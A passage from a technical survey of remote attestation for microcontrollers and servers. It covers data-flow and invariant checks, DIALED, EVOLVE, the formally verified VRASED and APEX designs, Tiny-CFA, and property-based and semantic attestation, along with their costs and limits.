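The verifier has the code, the starting state and every x_t, so it can compute each state in turn and reach the same state as the device. This works even after a memory error, because the code and the inputs also determine what an overflow does. The attacker can trigger the error only through an input, and the input is in the log.

On three small applications (a syringe pump, a fire sensor and a distance sensor), DIALED added 1% to 20% to the code size and running time of Tiny-CFA. Tiny-CFA's instrumentation accounts for most of the total. DIALED needs extra hardware only for APEX, and the table gives that hardware in the units of a reconfigurable chip.

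| Design | Logic units (LUTs) | Registers | Records data as well as the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP430 processor alone | 1,904 | 691 | – |
| LO-FAT | +3,192 | +4,256 | no |
| LiteHAX | +1,596 | +2,128 | yes |
| DIALED | +302 | +44 | yes |

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues compare all the designs with the MSP430, although LO-FAT and LiteHAX extend a larger RISC-V processor. The table therefore shows how much such circuits would add to the cheapest devices, not how much they add to the RISC-V processor.

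The log grows with the amount of data the operation reads. A sensor that delivers a thousand two-byte readings per second produces 2 kB of log per second. These microcontrollers usually have between 4 and 16 kB of data memory, so the log would fill it in 2 to 8 seconds even if it held nothing else. A single greyscale image of 320 by 240 pixels is 77 kB, more than the roughly 64 kB of memory that such a device can address. The instrumentation also logs a value each time the program reads it, so a program that goes through a global array a hundred times logs the array a hundred times.

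The equation also assumes that nothing else affects the state. An interrupt that changes the operation's data can occur at any instruction, so the device would have to log when it occurred and what it changed. If two threads share memory, the result can depend on which writes first, so the log would also need the order of their accesses. DIALED avoids such cases because its operations are short and run alone.

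The verifier must also repeat the device's work. A desktop computer can easily emulate a 16 MHz microcontroller, but the verifier would need a machine about as powerful as a busy server to repeat everything that server does.

### Checking the state of memory

A verifier can also check whether the program's memory is in a state that an honest run could reach. A condition that holds in every honest run is called an invariant. For example, one invariant of the injection program is that `set` is always 1.

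Sun and colleagues mention ReDAS, a 2009 system that attested dynamic properties of running programs. It checked relations between global variables and structural rules, such as that each return address on the stack must point to the instruction right after a call. The structural rules apply to nearly every program, but the relations differ from one program to the next.

Similar checks can cover an operating system's kernel. Linux keeps a list of all processes, which administrators' tools read, and separate queues from which it picks the next process to run. Malicious software can hide a process by removing it from the list while leaving it in a queue. The kernel's code and execution path may look normal, but a checker can find a process that is in a queue and not in the list. The checker needs protection from the kernel it examines, so Copilot, a 2004 design, ran its monitor on a separate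 coprocessor.

Such a check describes only the moment when it runs. Suppose a checker tests the injection program once a minute, and an attacker sets `set` to 0 just before a five-second injection and back to 1 just after it. The checker has about a one-in-twelve chance of seeing the wrong value, or none if the attacker knows the schedule. With a hash chain or a log, however, an attacker cannot undo an entry once the root of trust has recorded it.

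The checker can instead run at chosen events, as ReDAS did at system calls. To avoid detection, an attacker then has to finish and clean up between two calls. Hu and colleagues found this realistic when they examined TASR, a defence that moves a program's code to new random addresses around system calls that read or write. A data-oriented attack that needs no further messages from outside can do all its work between two such calls.

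A snapshot can also raise false alarms. A kernel that adds a process updates the process list and the run queue one after the other, so a checker that reads them between the two updates finds them inconsistent. The checker can pause the system, which takes time, or check again later, which gives an attacker another interval to exploit.

### Checking every write in a confidential virtual machine: EVOLVE

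*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a data check to server programs. Its system, EVOLVE, serves machine-learning models inside a virtual machine that Intel TDX protects from its host. The threat model includes an attacker who corrupts pointers to overwrite the inputs, the outputs or the record of the run.

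EVOLVE checks addresses, as data-flow integrity does, but with a much simpler rule. A compiler extension replaces each write outside the stack, and each call through a stored address, with a call to a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor checks whether the code attempting the write belongs to the operation the client requested. A flag starts at 1, and the monitor sets it to 0 on any violation. At the end, the hardware-signed report covers the flag, the input and the output.

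With this rule, nobody has to mark individual variables, but it mainly detects interference from outside an operation. If the injection program ran as one operation, the instruction that writes past the end of `settings` would be part of that operation. The monitor would probably allow the write, since `set` is the operation's own data.

Chantasantitam and colleagues leave writes to local variables unchecked because they reason that a pointer to the stack cannot point to the protected areas. This holds for a simple variable, but a write to a local array with an unchecked index could reach those areas unless the compiler extension treats such writes separately.

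The average time per request rose to 1.07 times the original for decision trees and 2.13 times for a small neural network. Both are simple classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence about large models. This coarse check roughly doubled the neural network's time per request, which suggests that tracking individual variables in a busy server program would slow it much more.

### Who decides which data matters?

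De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object to OAT because its security depends on programmers marking the right variables. They argue that a scheme should not rely on programmers' judgement, since most exploitable bugs are programmers' mistakes. Sun and colleagues had described marking as optional for detecting data-oriented programming in the earlier OAT paper, because such attacks corrupt variables that decide branches and loops, and the compiler finds those variables by itself.

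That reasoning fits an attack that raises `connect_limit` to keep the file-transfer loop running. It is weaker for ProFTPD, whose main loop runs forever by design, so an attacker can send a new message for each gadget without corrupting the loop's condition. Some of the gadgets' operands also don't affect any branch. The reasoning does not cover `set` either. A programmer who overlooked the missing index check might well have overlooked the need to mark a variable that holds a constant.

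DIALED moves this decision from the programmer to the verifier. When the verifier replays the operation, it sees a write to the address just after `settings[7]`. To recognise this as an attack, it has to know that the array ends there, which it can learn from the source code but often not from the binary alone. If other code had already changed `set` before the operation began, the log would contain the value 0 but not the write, and the verifier would have to know that the pump is on port 1 to recognise the attack.

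Even so, postponing the decision about what to check helps. If someone discovers a year later that the index needed a check, the verifier can search its stored DIALED logs for requests with an index above 7. OAT would have kept no evidence about `set` unless someone had marked it beforehand.

Invariants involve the same choice. A tool can infer them by running a program many times and recording which relations always hold. If every test used port 1, the tool would infer that `set` is always 1. Checking this invariant is useful here, but it would also raise a false alarm when a technician legitimately moved the pump to port 2. Someone writing invariants by hand can avoid this mistake but may leave out the variable that an attacker later targets.

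None of these methods shows that an input was true. In Sun and colleagues' robot arm example, the attacker tampers with a sensor and uses it to send an overlong input that corrupts the arm's command. OAT can detect the corruption. If the same sensor sent a false reading of normal length, the program would process it correctly, every value would match its last definition, and a replay would give the same result.

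## How can a microcontroller prove that a given function ran?

The log that DIALED sends is useful only if the operation that wrote it ran from start to end. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues get that guarantee from APEX, which produces a proof of execution on chips with almost no security hardware.

Typical low-end microcontrollers, such as Texas Instruments' MSP430 and Atmel's AVR ATmega, have 8- or 16-bit processors that run at 1 to 16 MHz and can address about 64 kB of memory. Their programs usually run without an operating system. They also lack a memory management unit, the circuit that keeps programs on larger computers out of each other's memory, and every instruction has the same privileges. Malware anywhere on the device can therefore read a secret key from memory, rewrite any function, or skip a function and fake its result. A TPM would protect the key, but the cheapest one costs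 about ten times as much as an MSP430, according to *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced APEX.

### Attestation code in read-only memory

Hybrid attestation splits the root of trust between software and hardware. A program in read-only memory computes the report, so the chip needs no hash circuit. A small hardware monitor enforces rules that software on such a chip cannot, most importantly that no other program can read the key. SMART (2012) was the first such design for low-end microcontrollers.

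VRASED, which De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, built for the MSP430, is a hybrid design with machine-checked proofs. The device and the verifier share a secret key K, also kept in read-only memory. When a challenge arrives, the attestation code computes:

```
one-time key = KDF(K, challenge)
report       = HMAC(one-time key, attested memory)
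```

KDF derives a new key from an old one. HMAC is a standard message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The verifier does the same computation over the memory contents it expects and compares the two results.

The monitor reads seven signals from the processor core. They show the address of the current instruction (the program counter), whether an interrupt is occurring, whether the processor is reading or writing memory and at which address, and the same for direct memory access (DMA), which lets other circuits use memory without the processor. Its only output is a wire that resets the chip before the next instruction. It does so if any of these rules is broken:

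- Only the attestation code may read the key.
- The attestation code must start at its first instruction and leave from its last.
- No interrupt may occur while it runs.
- Only the attestation code may use a reserved 2.3 kB area of memory for its working data, and it may write nowhere else except to the place for the result.
- DMA may never access the key or the reserved area, and must be inactive while the attestation code runs.

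Without the second rule, malware could jump into the middle of the attestation code and run fragments of it that have access to the key. An interrupt could expose values derived from the key, or give malware time to copy itself from memory the code has not yet hashed into memory it has already hashed. The resets don't help an attacker much, because malware can crash an ordinary MSP430 anyway.

### Checking the monitor against its rules

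De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote each rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next step". With PC for the program counter, the rules for reading the key and for entering the attestation code are:

```
G { PC outside the code  and  reading  and  address in key area
        → reset }

G { no reset  and  PC outside the code  and  X(PC inside the code)
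        → X(PC = first instruction)  or  X(reset) }
```

The monitor consists of small state machines. The one for entry and exit has five states: outside the code, at the first instruction, in the middle, at the last instruction, and reset. It can reach the middle only through the first instruction. A translation tool converts the monitor's hardware description into input for the model checker NuSMV. NuSMV then examines every state the monitor can reach, whereas a test would try only some of them. Verifying all the rules together took 0.28 seconds on a desktop computer.

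These rules support two broader guarantees, soundness and security. Soundness means that the report is the correct HMAC of the attested memory as it stood when the attestation code began. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define security as a game in which the attacker controls all other software on the device, can run the attestation code as often as it likes, and receives a random challenge. The attacker wins by returning a valid report for contents that the memory did not hold. A theorem prover checked that the rules, together with a model of the processor and the correctness of the HMAC code, imply soundness and keep the key secret. A conventional mathematical proof then shows that anyone who wins the game could also forge HMACs, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

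This work also exposed a flaw in SMART, an earlier design that assumed a program can disable interrupts instantaneously. The disable instruction actually takes effect after a short delay, and an interrupt during that delay could compromise the key.

### One flag for a complete run

A VRASED report shows that a function was in memory but not that it ran. Running the function first and attesting it afterwards isn't enough either, because malware could run its own version, restore the genuine code, and then request the report.

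APEX (2020), which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues first called VAPE, adds a second monitor beside VRASED's. The verifier's request contains a challenge and four addresses, which mark the start and end of the function and of the memory area for its output. Untrusted software copies these into a small area called the metadata. The metadata also contains a one-bit flag, EXEC, which software can read but can't change because the chip has no wires through which software could write to it.

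EXEC changes from 0 to 1 only when the processor reaches the function's first instruction. Any of the following events clears it:

| Event | What the attacker could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Anything writes to the function's code | Run other code, then restore the original |
| The processor enters the function anywhere but the first instruction, or leaves it anywhere but the last | Run only part of the function |
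| An interrupt occurs while the function runs | Change intermediate results, or resume at a different instruction |
| DMA is active while the function runs | Change intermediate results |
| Code outside the function, or DMA, writes to the output area | Replace the output |
| Anything writes to the metadata | Change the addresses, or attach a new challenge to an old run |
| The addresses are inconsistent, or the function overlaps the attestation code | Confuse the monitor about what to protect |
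| The chip resets | Claim a run that never finished |

Unlike a violation of VRASED's rules, these events don't reset the chip. The device keeps running, but it can't prove that the function ran until the function runs again from its first instruction.

Afterwards, the VRASED code computes the final report:

```
H = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), function's code, output, metadata)
```

The device sends H and the output. The verifier recomputes H from the expected code, the received output and EXEC = 1, and accepts only if the two values match.

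### An honest run and two spoiled ones

Suppose the function is a fire sensor's measuring routine, with simplified addresses:

```
e000  read the temperature port into r5
e002  convert r5 to degrees
e004  write r5 to the output area
e006  return to the main program
```

The room is at 71 degrees, but malware on the device tries to report 21. In one attack, it uses an interrupt to change register r5 halfway through the function, and in another, it overwrites the output after the function finishes. The table shows the value of EXEC after each step.

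| Step | Honest run | Interrupt | Late write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main program stores the addresses and challenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e000 reads the port | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e002 converts the reading to 71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interrupt handler changes r5 to 21 | – | 0 | – |
| e004 writes r5 to the output area | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e006 returns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Malware writes 21 to the output area | – | – | 0 |
| Attestation code computes H | 1 | 0 | 0 |
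| Output | 71 | 21 | 21 |

In both attacks the device computes H with EXEC = 0, so H doesn't match the value the verifier computes with EXEC = 1. The malware can't compute the expected value without the key. The verifier learns that the proof failed, but it can't tell from a single bit whether the cause was an attack, a loss of power or a harmless timer interrupt.

The malware can still run the genuine function many times after the challenge arrives, read each output, and request a report only for the one it prefers. All these runs are valid, so malware on a sensor with noisy readings could report the lowest one. A short deadline for the reply would limit the number of runs. APEX protects the function's data only while the function runs, so malware can also change that data beforehand, such as a calibration constant in ordinary memory.

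### Path evidence from a proof of execution

A proof of execution doesn't protect a function from its own bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2020) gives the example of a syringe pump that copies the commands it receives into a five-element array. A sixth value overwrites the return address with the address of the instruction just after the overdose check. The pump skips the check, but every instruction it executes belongs to the function, so EXEC stays 1.

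Tiny-CFA solves this without additional hardware by including the execution path in the output. A tool adds instructions that log the destination of each return and indirect jump, and the result of each conditional branch, in APEX's output area. The ordinary output fills this area from the bottom and the log fills it from the top. In the pump attack, the log contains the false return address, and H covers the log.

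The difficulty is that the function writes its own log, so an attacker who has hijacked the function might use it to erase the evidence. C-FLAT avoids this by keeping its record in the Secure World, which these chips don't have. Tiny-CFA reserves one register, r4 on the MSP430, to hold the address of the next free log entry, and adds three checks:

- After each write to an address computed at run time, the program checks whether the write landed in the used part of the log, and stops if it did.
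- After each new entry, it checks that r4 still points inside the output area. Otherwise an attacker could keep jumping until the address wrapped around and new entries replaced old ones.
- At the start, it checks that r4 points to the top of the output area but does not set it. The calling program has to do that. If the function set r4 itself, a hijacked jump back to that instruction would restart the log, whereas a jump out to the calling program clears EXEC.

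The tool does not log jumps to fixed addresses, and for simple loops it logs only the condition that ends the loop. A one-second delay loop on such a chip can take millions of passes, so a full record would not fit in memory.

### What the three designs cost

The hardware figures count logic units (LUTs) and registers, as in the earlier comparison of DIALED with LO-FAT and LiteHAX. The unmodified processor, an open-source version of the MSP430, has 1,904 LUTs and 691 registers.

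| | VRASED | APEX (includes VRASED) | Tiny-CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added LUTs | 60 | 302 | 302 |
| Added registers | 30 | 44 | 44 |
| Added memory | 4.5 kB read-only, 2.3 kB data | as VRASED, plus 9 bytes | as APEX, plus a log of 30 to 2,068 bytes |
| Size of the attested function | unchanged | almost unchanged | +82% to +91% |
| Running time of the function | unchanged | unchanged | +2% to +52% |
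| Time to compute the report | 0.45 s for 4 kB at 8 MHz | up to 0.9 s for 8 kB | grows with code and log |

APEX therefore adds about 16% to the processor's LUTs and 6% to its registers. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report increases of 12% and 2%, measured against a chip that already has VRASED. The 2018 paper lists VRASED as adding 122 LUTs instead of 60 because it uses a smaller figure for the unmodified processor. Sancus, an all-hardware attestation design, attests 4 kB almost three times as fast as VRASED but needs about twelve times as many additional LUTs.

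Memory may be a tighter limit than logic. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe VRASED's reserved area as about 3% of the address space, but it takes up 14% to 57% of the data memory, because these chips have only 4 to 16 kB. The reserved area and the fire sensor's 2,068-byte log total 4,400 bytes, more than the data memory of the smallest chip. Some VRASED variants erase their working data instead of reserving memory for it. They require the chip to clear its memory at every start, and the simplest takes twice as long to compute a report.

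The Tiny-CFA paper tested three programs, and the fire sensor also had the 52% increase in running time. The syringe pump slowed by less than 2%, because it spends most of its time in delay loops that the tool logs only once. The paper calls this better than C-FLAT, which it says has an overhead of 76%. That figure is probably a misreading, because it matches the average share of C-FLAT's added time spent on hashing in Abera and colleagues' two tests, not a slowdown.

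### Letting interrupts through

Many embedded programs can't run without interrupts. The APEX prototype includes a function that sounds a fire alarm for two seconds. To prove that it ran, the device has to ignore every timer, radio message and button for those two seconds, because any interrupt would clear EXEC.

Allowing interrupts without restrictions would reopen the attack on r5. The APEX paper suggested allowing them if their handlers, the routines that respond to them, can't change during the run and the report covers their code. *ASAP* (2022) implements this. A developer links the handlers that the function needs into the protected memory region. The hardware also protects the interrupt vector table, the list of addresses the processor uses to find each handler. The report covers this table too, so malware can't redirect an interrupt to its own code without the verifier noticing. *ASAP*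 reports that this takes less hardware than APEX and adds no running time or memory use.

In return, the verifier has the extra work of judging whether the handlers could harm the function's result at any point where they might interrupt it. The attested code shows what the handlers could do, but by itself it doesn't show when an interrupt occurred.

*ISC-FLAT* (2023) deals with the same conflict in control-flow attestation on chips with TrustZone, without moving the handlers. Before the attested program starts, trusted code in the Secure World places a dispatcher between the interrupts and their handlers. When an interrupt arrives, the dispatcher switches on protections for the program, then passes control to the ordinary handler. When the handler finishes, the dispatcher ensures that the program resumes at the right place with its saved state. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust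 the handlers, but the chip needs a Secure World.

### Proofs on chips already on sale

VRASED, APEX and ASAP all need changes to the processor, so no existing MSP430 can use them. Arm's newer Cortex-M microcontrollers have TrustZone-M, a version of TrustZone that provides similar protections. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) relies on two of them. TrustZone-M isolates the Secure World's memory, and it lets ordinary software call Secure World functions only at predefined entry points. These protections correspond to VRASED's rules on reading the key and entering the attestation code.

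Atomic execution is harder to guarantee. *SMARM+* (2026) explains that the two worlds share one processor core and one interrupt controller, so an interrupt for ordinary software can pause Secure World code. The Secure World can prevent this by disabling all interrupts, but this disrupts the device's other tasks, as it does in APEX.

The 2024 paper uses these features for "stateful" proofs of execution, which also cover data that a function keeps from one run to the next. This addresses weaknesses like the one in the calibration constant example. The paper applies these proofs to collecting data from many devices. In federated learning, for instance, each device trains a model on its own data and sends only the result, and a compromised device can poison the shared model with a made-up result. A proof of execution shows that the genuine training function produced what the device sent.

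*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) extends proofs of execution to devices that must meet deadlines. Its public prototype, PEARTS, is for systems such as FreeRTOS, a small operating system whose scheduled switches between tasks would clear APEX's flag.

Computing the report can cause missed deadlines. VRASED needs nearly half a second without interrupts to hash 4 kB. *SMARM+* studies shuffled measurement, which hashes blocks of memory in a random order and allows interrupts between them. Malware can move during these interrupts, but it can't predict which block will be hashed next. It may still escape by chance, so a single check may not detect it.

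### What the formal proofs leave out

The proofs for VRASED and APEX cover the monitors' full hardware description. The HMAC code comes from HACL*, a cryptographic library whose proofs show that the code computes the right result, stays within its memory and doesn't branch on secret data. APEX increases the number of rules from 10 to 20. Verification time rises from 0.4 seconds to about three minutes because the checker has to cover every choice of the function's addresses, which suggests that the method would quickly become impractical for a larger design.

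Everything else is assumed, beginning with the correctness of the processor. The proofs assume that the program counter always shows the current instruction, that the memory and interrupt signals are accurate, and that a reset clears the registers. If an error in the core violated one of these assumptions, the guarantee would fail even though the proofs were still valid.

Two more assumptions are that the compiler translates the HMAC code faithfully and that its compiled functions leave nothing behind in the registers they used. The first was needed because no verified compiler for the MSP430 existed. Calling conventions often require a function to restore only some registers, so anyone who reuses the design should check that the compiled code leaves none of the key in registers. HACL*'s proofs are in a different formal language from the rest, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues translated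 the result into temporal logic by hand.

The model excludes physical attacks, such as altering the read-only memory, inducing faults in the chip, or extracting the key through measurements such as power consumption. This is a serious omission for sensors in public places. Because the key is shared, an attacker who extracts it can forge every later report from that device.

The proofs don't cover bugs in the attested function either. APEX proves that the function ran as written, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave it to the verifier to test or verify the function beforehand. Tiny-CFA reveals some of these bugs when attackers exploit them, but its own additions have weaker assurance. A Python program of about 300 lines inserts the logging instructions, and the paper argues, without a machine-checked proof, that they can't be bypassed. If that program missed a branch, APEX would still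 prove that the function ran, but the log would be incomplete.

None of these proofs guarantees a reply, because malware that controls the device can skip the function or discard the report. Later designs such as ACFA and TRACES try to prevent this.

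## Can a system attest what a program does instead of its hash?

Nearly every scheme described so far needs a verifier that knows the exact binary on the device. This works for a manufacturer that ships one version of its firmware, but much less well for a bank or a film studio, whose customers choose their own software. In 2004, two groups of researchers proposed that computers attest properties of their software instead of its hash.

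### The trouble with a list of good hashes

A verifier usually wants to know whether a program obeys some security policy. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, object that a hash only identifies the program. A verifier that learns a program is version 5.1 still has to take the vendor's word that this version is safe.

Users install patches in different combinations, so a program with 20 independent patches can exist as 2^20 binaries, or about a million, not counting versions for different processors. The verifier's list of accepted hashes will always lag behind, and users may put off a security patch because installing it would make the program fail the check.

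Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, worry more about the power the list gives others. A company that can't analyse every configuration will accept a few popular ones, so a service may turn away a Linux user even though nothing is wrong with the machine. Anyone who sees the report also learns exactly what software the machine runs, which makes the machine easier to attack.

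Sealing, a related TPM function, encrypts data so that the TPM releases it only to a particular configuration. A routine patch can then lock the owner out of the data, and a software vendor could use sealing to stop a rival's word processor from opening its documents.

### Certifying that a configuration has a property

Sadeghi and Stüble suggest that a third party, trusted by both sides, should evaluate configurations and sign statements about them:

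```
certificate = Sign(certifier's key; configuration, property)
```

The configuration is the set of hashes that the TPM collected at boot. The property might be that the operating system strictly separates one program's memory from another's. A bank that requires this property can accept any configuration certified to have it, even one the bank has never seen.

With certificates, the long list still exists, but the certifier handles it once for all banks. It has to evaluate each patched version, or decide that the patch makes no difference, and issue a new certificate. Certificates also help with sealed data, since the system can move a sealed key to an updated configuration if that configuration has a certificate for the same property.

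If the machine sent the certificate with an ordinary TPM report, the bank would still see the configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble considered several ways to hide it. A redesigned TPM could check the certificate itself and sign only the property and the verifier's nonce, but this would require new chips. A software service on the machine could do this instead, but the verifier would then have to trust that service and the operating system beneath it. They considered the operating systems of the time unfit for this and proposed a very small security kernel instead.

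Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof that the configuration matches a valid certificate.

### Proving the match without showing it

Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, worked out the first concrete protocol of this kind. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who attacked the SSH server.) The certifier signs a configuration cs and a property ps by producing three numbers, A, e and v, that satisfy

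Z = A^e · R₀^cs · R₁^ps · S^v (mod n)

Z, R₀, R₁, S and n make up the certifier's public key. Cryptographers believe that nobody can produce such a triple for a new pair without the certifier's secret key.

To attest, the machine does the following:

1. The TPM picks a random number r and computes a commitment, C = g^cs · h^r (mod p), where g, h and the large prime p are public. The random r hides cs completely, but nobody can later claim that C contains a different configuration. The TPM signs C together with the verifier's nonce.
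2. The machine disguises the certificate. It picks a random w and replaces A with A·S^w and v with v − we. The extra factors cancel, so the equation still holds, but the verifier can't recognise the certificate.
3. The machine proves in zero knowledge that it knows numbers that satisfy both equations, with the same cs in each.

The verifier learns that a genuine TPM measured some configuration and that the certifier has certified this configuration for the property ps. The certifier can stay offline throughout.

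Revocation is harder. If someone finds a bug in a certified configuration cs_j, the machine has to prove that its hidden configuration isn't cs_j. Both sides compute G = C / g^(cs_j). The machine then picks a random number b and sends

D = h^(rb) · G^(−b)

If the two configurations are the same, G is h^r, so D is 1 and the verifier rejects the machine. Otherwise the factors of h cancel and D is a random-looking number. A further proof shows that the machine computed D correctly. The machine needs a separate D for each revoked configuration. At the recommended size of 1,632 bits per D, a list of a thousand would add about 204 kB to each attestation.

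Chen and colleagues allow that list to be either published or negotiated between the verifier and the machine. If verifiers could add any configuration, a company could declare every Linux configuration revoked, which would bring back the discrimination. The machine therefore has to reject lists it considers unjustified. Sadeghi and Stüble describe a similar loophole, in which a verifier that knows which configurations have each property excludes the ones it dislikes by demanding properties they lack.

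### What the certificate leaves open

Neither paper explains how a certifier establishes that a configuration has a property. Sadeghi and Stüble say the question is out of scope. They define a property informally, as an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement, and say that even content providers couldn't yet formally specify what they demand.

Both sides also have to trust the certifier fully. Chen and colleagues remark that, by common practice, such organisations are liable only for intentional misbehaviour and not for weaknesses they miss. The bank therefore bears the loss if the certifier overlooks a bug.

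For runtime attacks, the larger problem is that the configuration still comes from hashes taken at boot. Sadeghi and Stüble assume that nobody changes the system's state afterwards, and they admit that this is hard to achieve with ordinary operating systems. Suppose a certifier approves the login program from the first section for the property "only administrators get an administrator's session". An attacker who overflows the buffer and sets `auth` to true still gets a session, and the certificate remains valid. Property certificates deal with patches and privacy, but they provide no more evidence than a hash of how the program ran.

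### A virtual machine that watches its programs

Haldar and colleagues instead let a trusted component observe the program. This component is a language virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java, not the kind of virtual machine that a cloud provider rents out. A compiler translates Java into bytecode, a portable instruction set, and the virtual machine executes it. Bytecode retains information that native code loses, such as the types of variables and the relations between classes. The virtual machine also controls every step of execution, so it can inspect inputs and intermediate states.

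In the TrustedVM design, the operating system attests the virtual machine and its standard libraries by hash in the usual way. The attestation must cover the libraries because an attacker could otherwise replace Java's security manager with a weaker one. The virtual machine then reports facts about the programs running on it. A remote party can also send its own checking code, because bytecode runs on any machine that has a TrustedVM.

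They tested this with a simplified version of Gnutella, a decentralized file-sharing network. A "pong" message contains the address of a computer in the network, and a "query hit" identifies a computer as having a requested file. Clients accept these messages without checking them, so an attacker can flood the network with hits that list a victim's computer, which then receives the download requests.

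Haldar and colleagues modified Java's network class so that every outgoing message passes through a "protocol watcher" supplied by the remote party:

```
for each outgoing message:
    pong:       the address must be this machine's own
    query hit:  the file must exist on this machine
```

Suppose a machine at address 10.0.0.5 has one file, `song.mp3`, which contains only noise.

| Message | Watcher's verdict |
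|---|---|
| Pong with address 10.0.0.5 | allowed |
| Pong with address 10.0.0.9 | violation |
| Query hit for `film.avi` | violation |
| Query hit for `song.mp3` | allowed, although the file is useless |

The watcher doesn't depend on which client sent the messages, so it works unchanged with a competing client or a patched one. The rule for pongs fits only messages that a machine sends about itself. A client that relays another machine's pong would break the rule, and Haldar and colleagues had not yet built a checker for relayed messages.

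The watcher caused no measurable slowdown. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without it. That is about 2 milliseconds per message, with a spread of 0.14 milliseconds, so a check that took a tenth of a millisecond could have gone unnoticed. The result supports using the watcher for simple checks on network traffic, but not for heavier analysis in a busy program.

The other example was a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. The server sends each client a test suite that times a typical calculation and checks the accuracy of the machine's sine and cosine functions. The server uses the signed results to decide how much work to assign. The results attest the machine's capabilities but not how it carried out the assigned work, so a client that passes could still return a false answer.

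The prototype also had no trusted hardware. Its chain of certificates began in the operating system, so anyone who controlled the operating system could have forged the rest of the chain.

### Statements that a verifier can reason about

Haldar and colleagues noted that they had no language for expressing attestation requests. Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011) provided one in *Logical Attestation*, which describes an experimental operating system called Nexus. Programs in Nexus issue signed or otherwise attributable statements of the form "P says S". A verifier accepts a request if the verifier's policy follows logically from these statements.

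One example is a film studio that will stream only to players that can't copy the film. With hashes, it would keep a list of approved players. With Nexus, the user can send statements like these about any player, here running as process 12:

```
Nexus says:       process 30 speaks for IPCAnalyzer
process 30 says:  process 12 has no path to the file system
process 30 says:  process 12 has no path to the network
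```

IPCAnalyzer can establish this because the disk and network drivers in Nexus are ordinary processes, which other processes can reach only through message channels. It gets the list of current channels from the kernel and follows them outward from the player. If none of them leads to a driver, the player has no direct or indirect channel for saving or sending the film. The studio doesn't need to know which player it is, but it has to trust the analyser and the kernel, which it identifies by hash.

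A signed statement that today is before 19 March would be false by April, but anyone could still present it. For facts that can become false, Nexus has "authorities", processes that answer yes or no when asked and never issue a statement that others can store.

Nexus can also enforce a property instead of checking for it. Sirer and colleagues designed a monitor for internet routers, which tell their neighbours how many hops away a destination is. The monitor sits between a router and its neighbours and reads the messages in both directions. If the shortest route the router has received is five hops long, the router can't honestly advertise a four-hop route. The router's own software doesn't need to be changed or attested.

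The overhead is modest for a web application. In Fauxbook, a small social network built on Nexus, checking credentials took about a millisecond, or about 20 processor cycles when the system had already stored the decision from an earlier check.

### Attested runtimes inside TEEs

WebAssembly is a newer portable bytecode that compilers can produce from C, C++ and Rust. Developers have run WebAssembly runtimes inside enclaves and confidential virtual machines, where the host can't tamper with them. These environments provide the hardware root of trust that Haldar and colleagues lacked. The processor signs a hash of the runtime, and the runtime can add statements about the module it executes.

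Such a statement is easy to derive for a WebAssembly module, which can act on the outside world only through functions that it lists in advance and the runtime passes to it. If the list has no network function, the module can't open a connection, whatever its code does. A client could check the list instead of the module's hash. The module could still hide one customer's data in its ordinary reply to another.

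EVOLVE, the system for serving machine-learning models discussed earlier, has a similar structure, with an attested monitor in the role of the runtime.

A TEE protects the runtime from the host but not from malicious input. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, warn that Linux in a confidential virtual machine is just as vulnerable to such input as Linux anywhere else. They recommend arranging the system so that the property depends on a few parts that the attestation can measure.

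Their example is a computer that passes email from a restricted network to an open one. Every message has to go through four programs, which receive it, rewrite it, filter it and send it on. SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts which process may use which files and connections, keeps other software from inserting a message halfway. The attestation therefore has to cover only the four programs, their settings, the SELinux policy and the kernel that enforces it.

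A compromised kernel could ignore the policy, so another tool re-examines the running kernel for signs of tampering. It assumes that an attacker has to make a lasting change to the kernel to benefit. Thomas and colleagues report a performance overhead of about 1.3%. They also adapted the design to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors.

### How a property can fail

All these designs require trusting the component that checks or enforces the property. In TrustedVM, the trusted base includes the virtual machine, its standard libraries and the operating system, which together are far larger than the root of trust in C-FLAT or APEX. A bug in any of them can produce a false statement with a valid signature. The remote party also has to trust its own checking code.

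A more specific weakness is that Java programs can call native libraries, written in C, which the virtual machine doesn't interpret. The Gnutella watcher sits in Java's network class, so it wouldn't detect a message that a C library sent directly through the operating system. TrustedVM would have to forbid such libraries, attest each by hash, or leave the check to the operating system, as Thomas and colleagues do.

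A check can work correctly and still test the wrong thing. The watcher approves a file full of noise because its rule requires only that the file exist. Sirer and colleagues found a subtler case in Fauxbook, which must confine code from untrusted developers. A tool verified that the developers' Python programs imported only approved libraries. But Python lets a program look up and call its own internal functions, including the one that imports libraries, so a program could pass the check and still import anything. The researchers added a second tool that rewrites such calls.

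The Gnutella watcher only checks two rules as messages go past, whereas a verifier can search a control-flow log again later. Sha and colleagues define attestation broadly, as a claim about a target's properties backed by evidence, but their survey of control-flow attestation excludes designs that combine static attestation with run-time enforcement.

### Does bytecode miss the attacks that matter?

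When Abera and colleagues introduced C-FLAT, they objected that property-based attestation typically needs a third party, and that semantic attestation misses control-flow attacks on native code because it enforces policies on Java bytecode. Sadeghi, one of the C-FLAT researchers, had earlier proposed property-based attestation.

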